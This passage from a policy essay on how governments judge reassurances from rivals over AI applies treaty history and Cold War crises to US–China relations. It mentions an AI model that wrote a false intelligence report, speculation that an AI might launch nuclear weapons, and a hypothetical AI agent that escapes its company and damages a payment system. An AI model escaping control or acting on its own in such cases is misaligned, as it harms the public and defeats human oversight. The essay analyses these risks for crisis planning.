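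The Lahore agreements are a more awkward case. The promise to respect the Line of Control in Kashmir covered the activity India feared, and India could check it with its own patrols and aircraft. But a government planning an incursion would have signed too, and nothing showed that Pakistan's generals would honour their prime minister's word. An official using the criteria would have advised India to keep watching the mountains. This sound advice might not have prevented the surprise, because the gaps in Indian intelligence predated the summit.

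Checking the criteria against the record they came from only tests consistency, since we should expect them to fit it. Some of the answers, such as whether a measure would hold up under strain, were also available only in hindsight.

A fairer test needs a case that played no part in deriving the criteria. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* suggests the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the main naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The criteria would predict that the treaty gave useful information about battleships, which rivals could count, and much less about cruisers, because it limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number. This is roughly what happened. The powers competed in building cruisers, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, two years before its limits lapsed. But this is only one more case, and historians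 know how it ended. It would be better to score the AI measures of 2026 now, seal the scores, and compare them with what has come to light by 2030.

The R Street Institute draws a different lesson from the naval treaty and the germ weapons ban. It supports talks with China on shared concerns and crisis channels, but warns against enforceable limits on AI because other countries could use them to catch up. This is good advice about limits that nobody can check. Applied to all limits, though, it would exclude the agreements that reveal most about a rival, since an ambitious government finds a checkable limit much harder to accept than talks. The United States would then have to judge China's intentions only from measures that are easy to accept whatever those intentions are.

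### The cost of too much suspicion

A government that doubts every reassurance can still make a disastrous mistake. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The information was false, but the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026) relays the story from CNN in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* and stresses that people supervised the model directly. Every version of the pledge on human involvement in military AI would have allowed what happened. A rule requiring someone to confirm such a claim with a separate source before using force would have been more relevant.

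A receiver who expects the worst from a rival is more likely to accept a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on Cold War doctrine might have chosen to launch nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis or the false alarm of September 1983. In the 1983 case, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles, partly because of a software fault. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was asking what a hostile rival would have done, and asking the same question protects a receiver from false reassurance.

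Suspicion can also become impossible to disprove. If a general reads a refused inspection as a sign of guilt and an accepted one as a sign of cunning, the general learns nothing from the rival's response. Before making a request, a government should decide which answer would lower its suspicion. If no answer would, it has no reason to ask.

Such a government will also get worse evidence over time. Honest rivals that open their laboratories and get no credit for it will be less willing to do it again, and as fewer honest governments accept visits, acceptance becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

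Partial reassurance can be valuable. Patell and Guest note that a government frightened of American AI needs only enough confidence in American restraint to rule out attacking first. If it expects to catch up eventually, that restraint has to last only until then. The government loses nothing by letting a modest signal raise its confidence from 60% to 65%, provided it keeps the precautions that still make sense at 65%.

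Stronger network defences, backup power and good intelligence analysts are precautions that help if the rival is hostile and do little harm if it isn't. Plans to sabotage the rival's data centres could also help against a hostile rival, but if the rival isn't hostile, they could start the conflict they were meant to prevent. Patell and Guest give a precedent for accepting some loss of advantage. At times during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

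### Using a channel in a crisis

Supporters of an AI hotline, including Lawfare, point out that leaders used the Moscow line to try to calm several Cold War crises. But Brezhnev also used it to send a false message about Afghanistan, and *Call Me Maybe*, a preliminary study of hotlines and global catastrophic risk, found little empirical evidence on whether they work. A government should therefore set up a channel, since it costs little, and plan for a crisis in which the channel fails or is used to deceive.

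Suppose a country's payment system starts to break down. A rival government sends a message saying that an AI agent has escaped from one of its companies and is causing the damage, and that nobody intended this. The country does not have to decide at once whether to believe the message.

A measure should first confirm that the message arrived. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. This would suit Chinese officials, who often need approval before they can reply. The sender would also know that the line works and that somebody has read the message.

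Next, the receiver should use the warning to protect its networks, whatever it thinks of the explanation. If the message includes the addresses the agent is operating from, engineers can block them after checking that this won't cut off anything vital.

When a government says that harm done by its AI agent was an accident, the rival should ask for something that an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as a working method of shutting the agent down. Suppose the rival thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If 80% of governments with a real accident would supply a working method, compared with 10% of attackers, receiving one raises the chance of an accident to 89%. The timing matters because an attacker that had already done the damage it wanted could hand over the method without losing anything. Some honest governments also won't know how to stop the agent, so failing to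 supply a method is weaker evidence of an attack than supplying one is of an accident.

While it waits for an answer, the receiver can raise its defences and delay any retaliation that would work just as well the next day. If the rival doesn't reply, the receiver should try another route before drawing conclusions. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts for one of the few successes between Washington and Beijing. In autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Donald Trump would start a crisis before the election, these contacts told the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley then reassured his Chinese counterpart by telephone. Failing to ask can be worse than getting an unreliable answer. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it did not ask Beijing whether they were serious.

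If the rival's help stops the attack, the receiver learns a good deal about whether the channel works and whether this incident was an accident, but very little about the rival's long-term aims, since an ambitious government would also want to avoid an accidental war. The receiver could learn more from a joint review of the computer logs, especially if its own records contradict part of the rival's story.
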